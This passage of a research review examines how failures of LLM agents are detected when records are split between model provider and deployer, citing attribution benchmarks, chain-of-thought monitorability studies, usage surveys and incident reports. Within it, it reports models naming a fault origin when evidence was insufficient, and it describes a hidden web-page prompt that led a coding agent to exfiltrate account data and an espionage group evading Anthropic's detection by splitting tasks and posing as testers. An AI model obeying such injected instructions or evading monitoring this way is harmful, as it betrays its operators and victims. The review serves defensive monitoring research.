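A model can score low without being wrong, because people disagree about which span an error belongs to. Madvil and colleagues found a TRAIL trace in which an agent made the same malformed tool call four times. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span twice and to the model's span twice, so a system that consistently chose the model's span would have lost marks on two of the four.

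Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues place the decisive error at the point where failure became inevitable, which may come after the first mistake. If the refund agent chose the wrong order and a policy check should have stopped it but didn't, the label would go on the policy check. An engineer who wanted to know why the model chose the coffee machine would need a different label.

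The position of the labelled errors can also inflate scores. In two of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, decisive errors clustered near the start of the run, so a program that always guessed an early step would do fairly well without reading the trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how far a method beats a guess based on position alone. Depending on how well that guess scores, a raw score of 30% could reflect real diagnostic skill or very little.

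### Which missing fields matter most

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when part of the record is missing. They removed each agent's inputs (its instructions and the messages it had received), the metadata (a description of the task, the agents and the system), or both:

| Record available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
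| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The agent's inputs mattered most for finding the step where a failure occurred. Without them, an investigator knows what the agent did but not what information it had at the time. The OpenTelemetry conventions leave these inputs out by default.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, examined the question with planted faults. They generated 312 traces, 96 without a fault and 216 with one, in which a chain of programs had to update a particular record, such as an order. Translated to the refund agent, a faulty run might go like this:

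1. An early step picks a label for the order to refund. The label is valid but belongs to the coffee machine.
2. Several unrelated steps run normally.
3. A later step looks up the label and gets the coffee machine's order number.
4. The refund tool correctly refunds that order.
5. A final check compares the result with the task and reports a failure.

Zhu and Pu asked five models from 2026 whether a run had failed and which step had introduced the fault. With the full trace, all five recognised nearly every failure, and the two best found the faulty step in 97.2% of cases. Zhu and Pu then reduced the same traces to a set of basic fields that fit the OpenTelemetry conventions. The models still recognised nearly every failure but found the faulty step in at most 0.5% of cases. In 99% of their answers, they blamed the step that changed the wrong record.

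Two features of the experiment's design limit how far its results apply to the retailer. Zhu and Pu chose the basic fields conservatively, and the conventions include optional message fields that could record the missing choice. More importantly, every faulty run ended with a failed check. The kettle conversation has no such check, and every span in it has a normal status, so the near-perfect detection scores don't apply to it.

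The researchers also removed one group of fields at a time. Without the fields that recorded which label a step had chosen, no model found the origin of any fault. This was partly because of how they built the test. They paired each faulty trace with another in which the same fault began at a different step, and the two were identical without those fields, so no method could have found more than half of the origins.

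More usefully for a deployer, the models found 86% to 100% of origins from only four groups of fields: who acted, what they chose, which record each label referred to, and the expected and actual results of the final check. The retailer could keep a similar record of each refund by logging the chosen order, the list it came from and the item the customer reported missing, without storing the whole conversation.

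Zhu and Pu used the twins for another test, in which the remaining record fitted two possible origins equally well. The right answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions allowed for it. Many models named a culprit anyway:

| Model | Found the origin with the full trace | Named an origin when the record fitted two | Same, when told to rule out alternatives first |
|---|---|---|---|
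| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

The stricter instruction made GPT-5.6 Sol more reluctant to answer even when the record identified an origin. It declined to name one in 34% of those cases, up from 24%. When a product depends on several companies, an unfounded answer could lead the retailer's engineers to spend a week pressing the model provider about a fault in their own database.

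The 97% also comes from artificial traces with one family of faults. When Zhu and Pu gave the same five models 218 of Chen and colleagues' traces, which contain natural failures, the models found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of them. With the content removed, they found none. (Zhu and Pu had shortened each request to 3,000 characters, so these results aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 30%.)

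### AgentSight and the operating system's records

All of these tests assume that the trace includes everything the agent did. An agent that can run commands on a computer can easily do things that its trace omits. For example, its framework may record a successful call to a tool named "execute script" without recording what the script did. The operating system can record that a process opened a file and contacted a server, but not what the agent was trying to achieve.

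Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a tool to connect the two records. It uses eBPF, a technology that lets small programs run safely inside the core of an operating system such as Linux. The tool works in four steps:

1. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model on the agent's own machine, at the point where the encryption software handles them as plain text.
2. It records what the agent's process does, such as starting programs, opening files and making network connections, and follows any further processes that it starts.
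3. It links these actions to the model's outputs. An action counts as related if it follows an output within 100 to 500 milliseconds, for example, or if a file name in the output also appears in the action.
4. It sends the combined record to a second language model, which assesses whether the actions fit the stated goal.

The developer doesn't have to add instrumentation to the agent, and the tool records commands even when the agent's framework fails to log them. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with the tool and three times without it. The tool slowed Claude Code by 3.4% when it analysed a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project. They advertise an overhead of less than 3%, which is true only of the average.

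They then tried AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send an outside server a file listing the machine's user accounts. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In the second case, the tool identified an agent that kept repeating a failed web search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, it showed that six coding agents were delaying one another by locking shared files.

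These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues give no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. A tool that reads everything an agent does on a busy server could produce many false alarms.

AgentSight would also help the retailer less than it would help a company with coding agents. The refund agent's important effects happen in a database and a payment system, probably on other machines, so AgentSight would record a network connection but not the change it caused. It could still capture the customer's message and the order number from the model traffic, even with OpenTelemetry's text capture off.

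### A tool that injects faults

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that lets developers deliberately inject faults into their own systems. It can delay or drop a message between agents, make a tool time out, or return a malformed response from a model. It records the run as an OpenTelemetry trace and marks the span where it injected the fault. Developers can compare this trace with one from a normal run to see how far the fault's effects spread.

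So far the researchers have validated the tool only with one-second delays. They used 30 programming tasks and ran each five times without a fault, five times with a delayed model call and five times with a delayed message between agents. The table gives the average additional running time for each second of delay:

| System | Delayed model call | Delayed message between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with two agents | 1.05 s | 1.30 s |
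| ChatDev, a team of agents that write software | 48.1 s | 59.2 s |

A few very slow runs must have raised the ChatDev averages, since the medians were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds. Agents can also take different routes through the same task in different runs. Seyedghorban and colleagues don't report how much the fault-free runs varied, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the delay caused.

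The validation also doesn't test whether anyone could find an unmarked fault in the trace. The tool can't diagnose faults automatically yet, so developers have to inspect the traces themselves. Most of the faults on its current list are technical breakdowns, many of which conventional monitoring might also catch. The list doesn't include a valid request for the wrong order, a fault that Wang and colleagues planted in the experiment on detection lag.

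### Monitors with and without the model's reasoning

Deployers usually can't read a model's full reasoning, so it matters how much worse a monitor performs without it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use a model's written reasoning to tell that the model is taking a dangerous action. Such monitoring works only if the action requires reasoning and the incriminating part is written legibly. If the refund agent could pick the wrong order without writing about the choice, even the full reasoning wouldn't help a monitor.

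*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors that receive only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or everything. The models are an experimental type that passes text through the same layers several times before producing each word. Monitors that received only the actions did much worse than the other two.

The researchers looked for the reason in tasks where the prompt contained a cue that could influence the answer. In several examples from a small 1.4-billion-parameter model, the link between the cue and the answer was explicit in the reasoning but missing from the final answer, even though the prompt had asked for a brief explanation. The researchers note that they picked these examples as illustrations, and that they aren't evidence that the model was deliberately hiding anything.

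*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* gives a deployer reason to expect a disadvantage, but results from a small experimental model can't establish how large it would be with a commercial one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that practical monitors of reasoning can outperform practical monitors of outputs. The advantage depends on what the reasoning contains.

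For some faults, other records may be more useful than the reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue that the main gap in earlier datasets is the missing input to each model call, whether or not the logs include reasoning. In Zhu and Pu's experiment, the decisive fields contained the label a step chose, not an explanation of the choice. The retailer can record both the input and the choice without the provider's help. The reasoning would matter more if the retailer had a complete record of the two orders and still needed to know why the model confused them.

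### How the test faults differ from faults in a live product

Almost every trace in the labelled benchmarks contains an error. Who&When and TraceElephant consist entirely of failed runs, and 144 of TRAIL's 148 traces have at least one labelled error. These benchmarks therefore barely test whether a model can tell that an ordinary run is fine, which is most of what a monitor does in a live product. Zhu and Pu included clean runs, but the failed runs were easy to identify because they contained a failed final check.

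The mix of errors also depends on the researchers' choices. In TRAIL, 42% of the errors were badly formatted outputs or failures to follow instructions. Deshpande and colleagues had added constraints to the bug-fixing agent's prompt, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors. A refund agent with a short prompt and two tools would probably make fewer formatting errors, and its most expensive errors might be valid calls with the wrong order number. The retailer can't assume that a method with a high score on TRAIL would find such calls.

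None of these experiments divides the record between two companies. The closest is the version of Chen and colleagues' test that withholds the inputs, but it matches neither company's view because both handle the input to every model call. Researchers could test a divided record with the existing traces by giving one investigator only the requests and responses that passed through the provider and another only the retailer's spans. They could then count the faults each investigator found alone and those the two found only after combining their records.

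## Studies of live traffic and surveys of practitioners

Researchers have studied how agents behave outside experiments, and who monitors them, either by analysing the requests that reach a company's servers or by questioning the people who build agents.

### A million tool calls on Anthropic's API

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use. A Claude model rated each call on two scales from 1 to 10, one for the harm that an error could cause and one for how independently the agent seemed to be acting. It also judged what safeguards were in place. The main results look reassuring:

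| Share of tool calls | What the model judged | What it could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval | A safeguard in the customer's own software may not show in the request |
| 73% | A human appears to be in the loop in some way | Text written by a person can look like supervision |
| 0.8% | The action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | The action may never have happened, or may have been a test |

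The refund agent shows how these errors could arise. The request that led to the $240 refund included a message from the customer, so the model might have counted her as a human in the loop, although she never approved the amount. When Anthropic's researchers checked some labels by hand, they found that the model was nearly always right when it labeled a request as having no human involved, but sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. They therefore treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But if the retailer's refund function checked each order against the delivery records before paying, Anthropic would not see that safeguard.

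Anthropic also can't tell whether an action took place. Its sample includes agents that trade cryptocurrency, but the company doesn't know whether anyone's software executed the trades. It can't reliably separate real use from tests either. The riskiest group of calls it lists, with an average risk score of 6.0, involved hidden code for stealing API keys, and Anthropic believes that many calls of this kind came from security evaluations.

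The model identified human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

The averages reflect programming more than any other field, because software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls and every other field, including customer service, made up a few percent. This is partly because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents or conversations. A coding session with 200 file edits has 100 times as many chances to enter the sample as the kettle conversation, which has two tool calls, even if the two customers value their agents equally.

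### Why the provider can't join requests into sessions

Anthropic's researchers analysed single calls because they have "no reliable way" to link independent API requests into sessions. In the simplest case, a program could easily link requests by matching repeated text, as with the three requests in the kettle conversation.

Other agents are harder to follow. To save money, some shorten the conversation as it grows, so the old text no longer matches. Some hand part of a task to a second agent, which starts with an empty history. Two shoppers who open with "Where is my parcel?" may also send identical first requests. The conversation id in the OpenTelemetry conventions would identify which requests belong to the same conversation, but it goes to the retailer's own telemetry store, and only some proposals would have deployers pass such an identifier to the provider.

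A sampled call therefore includes the conversation up to that point but nothing that came later. The model that rated the coffee-machine refund would have had the customer's complaint and both orders, which were already in the conversation history, but not the message she sent an hour later to ask about the amount. Without sessions, Anthropic also can't count how many runs ended badly or measure how long its customers' agents worked before anyone stepped in.

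### How the analysis keeps conversations private

Anthropic's researchers could not read the calls they were counting. The analysis works roughly like this:

1. A Claude model answers a fixed set of questions about each call, using the deployer's instructions and the conversation so far. It can also answer that something is "not inferable".
2. The system groups similar calls into clusters and gives each a description, such as "Retrieve and display patient medical records for requesting users".
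3. It discards any cluster with too few different calls or too few customers.
4. The researchers work with the remaining descriptions and the average scores.

The third step protects customers, because a cluster with only one company in it could reveal that company's business. It also removes patterns found among only a few customers, so if one retailer's agent had an unusual fault, the cluster showing it would probably be removed before anyone at Anthropic learned of it.

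A fault that ended up in a large cluster would fare little better. Suppose a cluster of refunds has a typical risk score of 3, and the model gives the one refund in 100 that is wrong a score of 6. The average rises to 3.03. (These numbers are invented, and generous, since the model has little reason to score a wrong refund differently from a right one.)

Rao and colleagues cite the same trade-off between privacy and detail from a 2024 paper on Clio, Anthropic's tool for this kind of analysis. The paper also warns that Clio can't establish what a user intended. The method is therefore suitable for tracking broad changes, such as a shift of agents into finance, but not for finding a particular accident. Abuse monitoring needs a different method because somebody must eventually identify the account.

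### Whole sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code because the coding agent is its own product. The median turn, measured from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

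Supervision also changes with practice. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

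Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but two more mundane explanations would also fit. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the change may just reflect users finding the setting that turns this off. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

Even if Anthropic's interpretation is right, the finding doesn't apply to the retailer's refund agent. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works and has several minutes to interrupt the coding agent, whereas the refund agent issues a refund in half a second, in a conversation that no employee is following.

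The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic doesn't know whether it stopped at the right moments. A refund agent that asked "Do you mean the kettle?" would have avoided the problem, but an agent that has confused two orders may not be unsure, and so may not ask.

Anthropic later used the same kind of method to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This sample is larger, but it covers only one coding product, so it can't show how agents used by shops or banks behave.

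### Usage data from other companies

Some other companies have published usage studies, but these, like the Claude Code work, cover a company's own product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which Rao and colleagues cite, deals with OpenAI's chatbot, where no other company stands between the provider and the user. Anthropic mentions a 2025 analysis of Perplexity, a search company that also makes a browser agent, in which productivity and learning tasks were the most common.

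Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* examines the split from the deployers' side, using LLM telemetry from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers. An observability vendor can therefore compare many deployers, at least in aggregate. Datadog observes that a change to the model, the prompt or the retrieved data can alter speed, cost and failure rates without any obvious change in the code. An engineer at one retailer would struggle to distinguish the effects of such a change from normal variation.

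Datadog's data covers only companies that pay for monitoring and have connected it, and they are probably more careful than average. The coffee-machine refund would probably count as a success here too, because it produced no error code.

### NIST's workshops on monitoring

Rao and colleagues asked people what stops them from monitoring AI systems well. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 invited outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks and extracts from the papers into themes, which produced six categories of monitoring:

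| Category | Question | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Is it the right order? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Did every request get an answer? |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and of high quality? | Did the customer understand what it had done? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Did a hidden instruction cause the refund? |
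| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Did the agent handle her data lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people widely? | Do some groups of customers get refunds less often? |

(The last column is an illustration and doesn't come from NIST.)

Several of the problems they collected, including partial information, concern the division of monitoring between companies. Participants complained that they couldn't see what outside applications would do with their data. A paper from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, likewise states that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. The same report includes both the retailer's complaint about its provider and the provider's complaint about the retailer.

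Fragmented logs were another problem. When a system runs on many machines, each part writes its own records, and communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same moment. This happens even inside a single company. In the refund case, an engineer would have to join the chat, payment and delivery records before asking the provider for anything.

Participants also didn't know where to send what they found. One asked when companies should report things "up vs down" the supply chain. Another did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole. A third asked who could act on a finding.

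Companies also have reasons not to report incidents, even if they know where to report them. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent, and a provider may have promised business customers not to share their logs. Participants mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one said that nobody builds monitoring features unless customers will pay for them.

These descriptions of obstacles are useful, but they don't show how common each obstacle is. The organisers made no recordings and quoted participants from notes. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, and some chose more than one role. Participants made comparatively few remarks about operational monitoring, which could mean that it works well or that the on-call engineers who handle it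 weren't there. The workshops and the literature search ended by June 2025, nine months before NIST published the results.

### How many teams trace and evaluate their agents

Two larger surveys from 2025 asked people who build agents how they work. University researchers led the first, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The second, *State of Agent Engineering*, is from LangChain, which sells LangSmith. nocode.tech's *The LangChain Report Proves Quality, Not Cost, Is Killing AI Agents* gives the LangChain survey's size and dates, and KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview* gives its figure for offline evaluation, which means testing an agent on examples with known answers.

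| | Pan and colleagues | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to November 2025 | November to December 2025 |
| Sample | 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use, plus 20 case studies | More than 1,300 practitioners |
| Interests | Gifts from 13 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP; some of the researchers work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo | Sells tracing and evaluation software |
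| Observability | Focus is on evaluation | 89% have some; 62% can inspect single steps and tool calls |
| Evaluation | 74% use human checks and 52% use a model as a judge (31 answers) | 52.4% run offline evaluations |

Among LangChain's respondents with agents in production, 94% reported some observability and 71.5% reported full tracing. So more than a quarter of these teams would be unable to open the record of a single refund and follow its steps. Teams with tracing might still lack the order numbers if they left text capture off.

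The sample probably overstates how many teams record and test what their agents do, because people who answer a tracing vendor's questionnaire are more likely than others to use tracing. The gap between the two LangChain rows is more informative than either number, since the same bias should raise both. Far more teams record what their agents do than test them against known answers. In an earlier edition, LangChain's *State of AI Agents*, 39.8% of respondents mentioned offline evaluation and 32.5% mentioned evaluation of live traffic. The rise in offline evaluation to 52.4% may be real, but the two editions had different respondents.

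Pan and colleagues received fewer answers but asked for more detail. Only 31 people with deployed agents answered the question about evaluation, so the 74% represents 23 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be from about 57% to 86%. It wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through Berkeley events, online groups and their own contacts. They advise against reading the results as fixed rates.

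Seventeen of the 20 teams interviewed used closed models, so they depend on a provider as the retailer does. Seventeen teams also wrote their own agent software instead of using a framework, so they probably have to add the spans for tools themselves. One team kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break its agents.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring in production and trials that compare two versions. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people check some of its work. Two of these teams said that the judge gives each output a confidence score, experts review the outputs with low scores, and staff also check a random sample of the rest. The experts see a bad output only if its score is low. If the coffee-machine refund got a high score, people could catch the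 mistake only if the refund was in the random sample.

Many teams reduce the need for monitoring by limiting what an agent can do. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One interviewed team let its agent write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system. A refund agent could similarly draft refunds for an employee to approve. But a ten-step limit would not have stopped the kettle conversation, which takes only two tool calls.

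### What the makers of agents publish

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, found that developers published a lot about what their agents could do but little about safety. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, repeated the study with 30 widely used agents, searching public sources up to December 31, 2025 for 45 pieces of information on each. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

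Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six provide summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve provide no usage monitoring, or only tell users when they reach a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues couldn't establish from public documents whether a customer can monitor a single run. (Where an agent runs on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, as nearly all of them do, the "visible reasoning" is probably a summary as well.)

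With HubSpot's Breeze agents, another company sits between the model provider and the deployer. HubSpot runs the platform on OpenAI's models, and a business customer builds an agent by filling in templates. If the retailer had built its refund agent this way, HubSpot could not have foreseen the retailer's particular use, and the retailer could not have inspected the model. The retailer might also have been unable to add its own spans. An agent that starts automatically, for example when a database record changes, can run without anyone's approval.

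Stopping such an agent can also be hard. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four agents that act on their own, including Breeze, had no documented way to do either. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole product, so a retailer with a faulty refund agent might also have to shut down the one that answers questions about parcels.

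Staufer and colleagues based the index on documents and did not test any of the agents. A feature they did not find may exist behind a customer login, and a documented feature may work badly.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the companies that make models, concerns the other end of the chain. Rao and colleagues quote its 2024 edition, according to which developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. This agrees with what Anthropic found when it studied its own API. (A newer edition came out in December 2025, too late for Rao and colleagues' review.)

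### Comparing the traffic with the surveys

Anthropic and Pan and colleagues measured different kinds of human involvement, so the closeness of their figures is a coincidence. Anthropic's model classified 73% of tool calls as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person seemed to take part in that particular action. Of Pan and colleagues' respondents, 74% used human checks, meaning that their teams had people verify at least some outputs. A retailer whose staff read 50 conversations a week would count toward the 74% even if no employee was involved in any of its refunds.

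Other figures differ because the studies count different things. Customer service makes up only a few percent of Anthropic's tool calls, yet customer support was one of the two most common uses of agents in Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, another vendor's survey. A survey counts each team once, while a traffic study counts every call, and coding agents make many calls. Traffic data is therefore better for finding where agents are busiest, and surveys are better for estimating how many companies expose customers to them.

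The two kinds of evidence support each other on how records are divided between providers and deployers. Anthropic had full access to its own servers but could not tell whether its customers' agents had carried out their actions or whether anyone reviewed those actions afterwards. Participants in NIST's workshops described the same gap from the other side. They had no reason to coordinate their answers, and Anthropic had little to gain from admitting how much it couldn't see.

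Neither kind of study measures detection lag. The presence of a safeguard in a tool call doesn't show that it worked, and a team with full tracing may take a month to open the right trace. One of Pan and colleagues' case studies comes closest. It covers an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, whose developers get feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting longer for approval. Pan and colleagues say they are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems. Such an audit could measure the lag if the records show both when an agent made a mistake and when somebody found it.

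## Case reports of failures in products built on another company's model

Published accounts of individual failures often include dates, which traffic studies and surveys lack. Four failures from 2025 and 2026 each have a published account from at least one of the companies involved.

Such accounts are a skewed sample because most of them begin with a problem that an outsider could see. The first people to notice three of the four failures were a consumer group testing a toy, programmers whose coding assistant had got worse, and a founder whose database had disappeared. A retailer that had overpaid a few refunds would have little reason to publish it. The accounts also can't be used to estimate failure rates, since nobody knows how many similar products ran over the same months without a fault, or with one that nobody found.

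### A teddy bear with a choice of models

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four talking toys. One was Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, which uses a language model to answer questions. In conversations of up to an hour, Kumma gave the researchers detailed explanations of sexual fetishes and advice on where to find knives, pills and matches.

Owners could choose the model through a web portal. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore attributes the sexual answers to the default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the advice about knives, pills and matches to a model from the French company Mistral. Even perfect monitoring of OpenAI's own traffic would therefore have missed the Mistral model's answers.

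The problem was visible in the text of the conversations. OpenAI received that text whenever the bear ran on GPT-4o, and FoloToy's software handled it whichever model was in use. OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer on its API and that it monitors and enforces them (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). But it suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report in mid-November, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that it paused sales once it became aware of the findings. Neither company has claimed that it noticed the problem before PIRG did.

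R.J. Cross, who oversaw the tests, said in a statement published by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, that toy companies could easily have spotted many of the issues if they had looked harder. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025) reports that PIRG's researchers themselves wrote that a child is unlikely to mention the word "kink" to a teddy bear. If no family had ever had such a conversation, even a careful search of the logs would not have revealed the problem. FoloToy could still have found it before selling the bear by talking to it, as PIRG did.

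Nobody has published the date when the bear first gave a buyer such an answer, so how long the problem went undetected is unknown. The only interval on record is the one day between PIRG's report and OpenAI's suspension.

The product continued after the suspension, and AFP reported that the bear had moved to a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy says its toys do not rely on any one model provider by default, which protects it against breakdowns but also makes it harder for any single provider to stop the product. FoloToy had more control than the providers, and it withdrew all its toys from sale.

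Sales resumed after about a week of review. By then the portal offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, though neither company confirmed to Landymore that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. PIRG later tested the bear again and found it "better behaved".

A month after the first report, journalists asked OpenAI about Alilo, another maker of AI toys. OpenAI said it was investigating whether Alilo was using its API. A provider knows its customers by their accounts, so it may not be able to tell quickly which account, if any, a retail product uses.

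### A spying campaign in which the operator was the attacker

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and assesses with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

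The group had built its own software around Claude Code, so it acted as the deployer. It had the records a deployer normally has, such as the overall plan and the results of each step. Because the group was also the abuser, there was no honest deployer who might have noticed the abuse and cut off the user responsible.

Anthropic had access to the requests, but the group had split its work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The operators also claimed to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. According to Anthropic, the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second.

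The targets had a third set of records, their own network logs. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of them had noticed an intruder before the company contacted them.

The detection lag is again unknown because Anthropic gives no start date. It says only that the false cover story kept the group undetected long enough to launch its campaign. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during the ten-day investigation that followed, so some may have stayed active for part of that time.

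Those bans stopped the group from using Claude through the accounts Anthropic had found. They could not remove an intruder from anyone's network, which is one reason Anthropic also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Almost everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic's traffic was also an unreliable record of what happened at the targets, because Claude's outputs sometimes presented passwords that didn't work as valid and public information as secret. Counting the successes reported in those outputs would have overstated the damage. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't say how. It also says it can see only what people do with Claude.

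### Three bugs that customers noticed first

The third failure had no attacker, and the fault was the provider's own. In August and September 2025, three bugs on Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- **Wrong servers.** From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that could take in much longer texts.
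- **Stray characters.** From August 25, a configuration error made the model occasionally produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- **Missing tokens.** To write each token, a model calculates how probable every candidate is and picks at random among the likelier ones. A fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable candidates sometimes removed the best one. An older workaround had hidden this fault until Anthropic took it out in late August.

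Evidence of the problem existed from the start, but it was spread across thousands of customers. The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the retailer's refund agent had used Sonnet 4 for its 3,000 model calls a day, about 24 of them would have gone to the wrong servers, and many of those would still have produced a good answer. The retailer's traces would have shown the right model name and a status of 200 but not the misrouting, because the OpenTelemetry conventions have no field for which group of the provider's machines handled a request.

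The problem also affected users unevenly. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later requests tended to go there too, so a few users had a bad experience while most noticed nothing. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse. During the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The peak on Amazon Bedrock was 0.18%. Two retailers using the same model could therefore have disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

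Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation in late August. It gives several reasons for the delay:

1. Complaints in the first weeks looked like the usual variation in feedback.
2. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.
3. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback.
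4. Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints to its own recent changes, so it didn't immediately connect the surge on August 29 with that day's change.

The missing-token bug was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

Only Anthropic could stop the bugs, because they were on its own machines, but one of them would have been easy to detect from outside. A retailer that stored the model's outputs could have run a short script to look for Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. Anthropic has since added a similar test to its release process.

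Deployers also had trouble judging the problem from the public notices. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from early September in which Anthropic said the first bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and had been resolved. In its later postmortem, Anthropic added that about 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and that the fix would reach all of Bedrock by September 18. A retailer on Bedrock that read the first notice could reasonably have stopped looking for the problem too early.

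### A second round of complaints in 2026

In the spring of 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. This time Anthropic had both halves of the record, since it had trained the model and built the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, which it had made between early March and mid-April. The table compares them with the bugs of 2025:

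| Fault | Began | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| Missing tokens | August 25 or 26 | September 4; September 12 for Opus 3 | 9–10; 17–18 |
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
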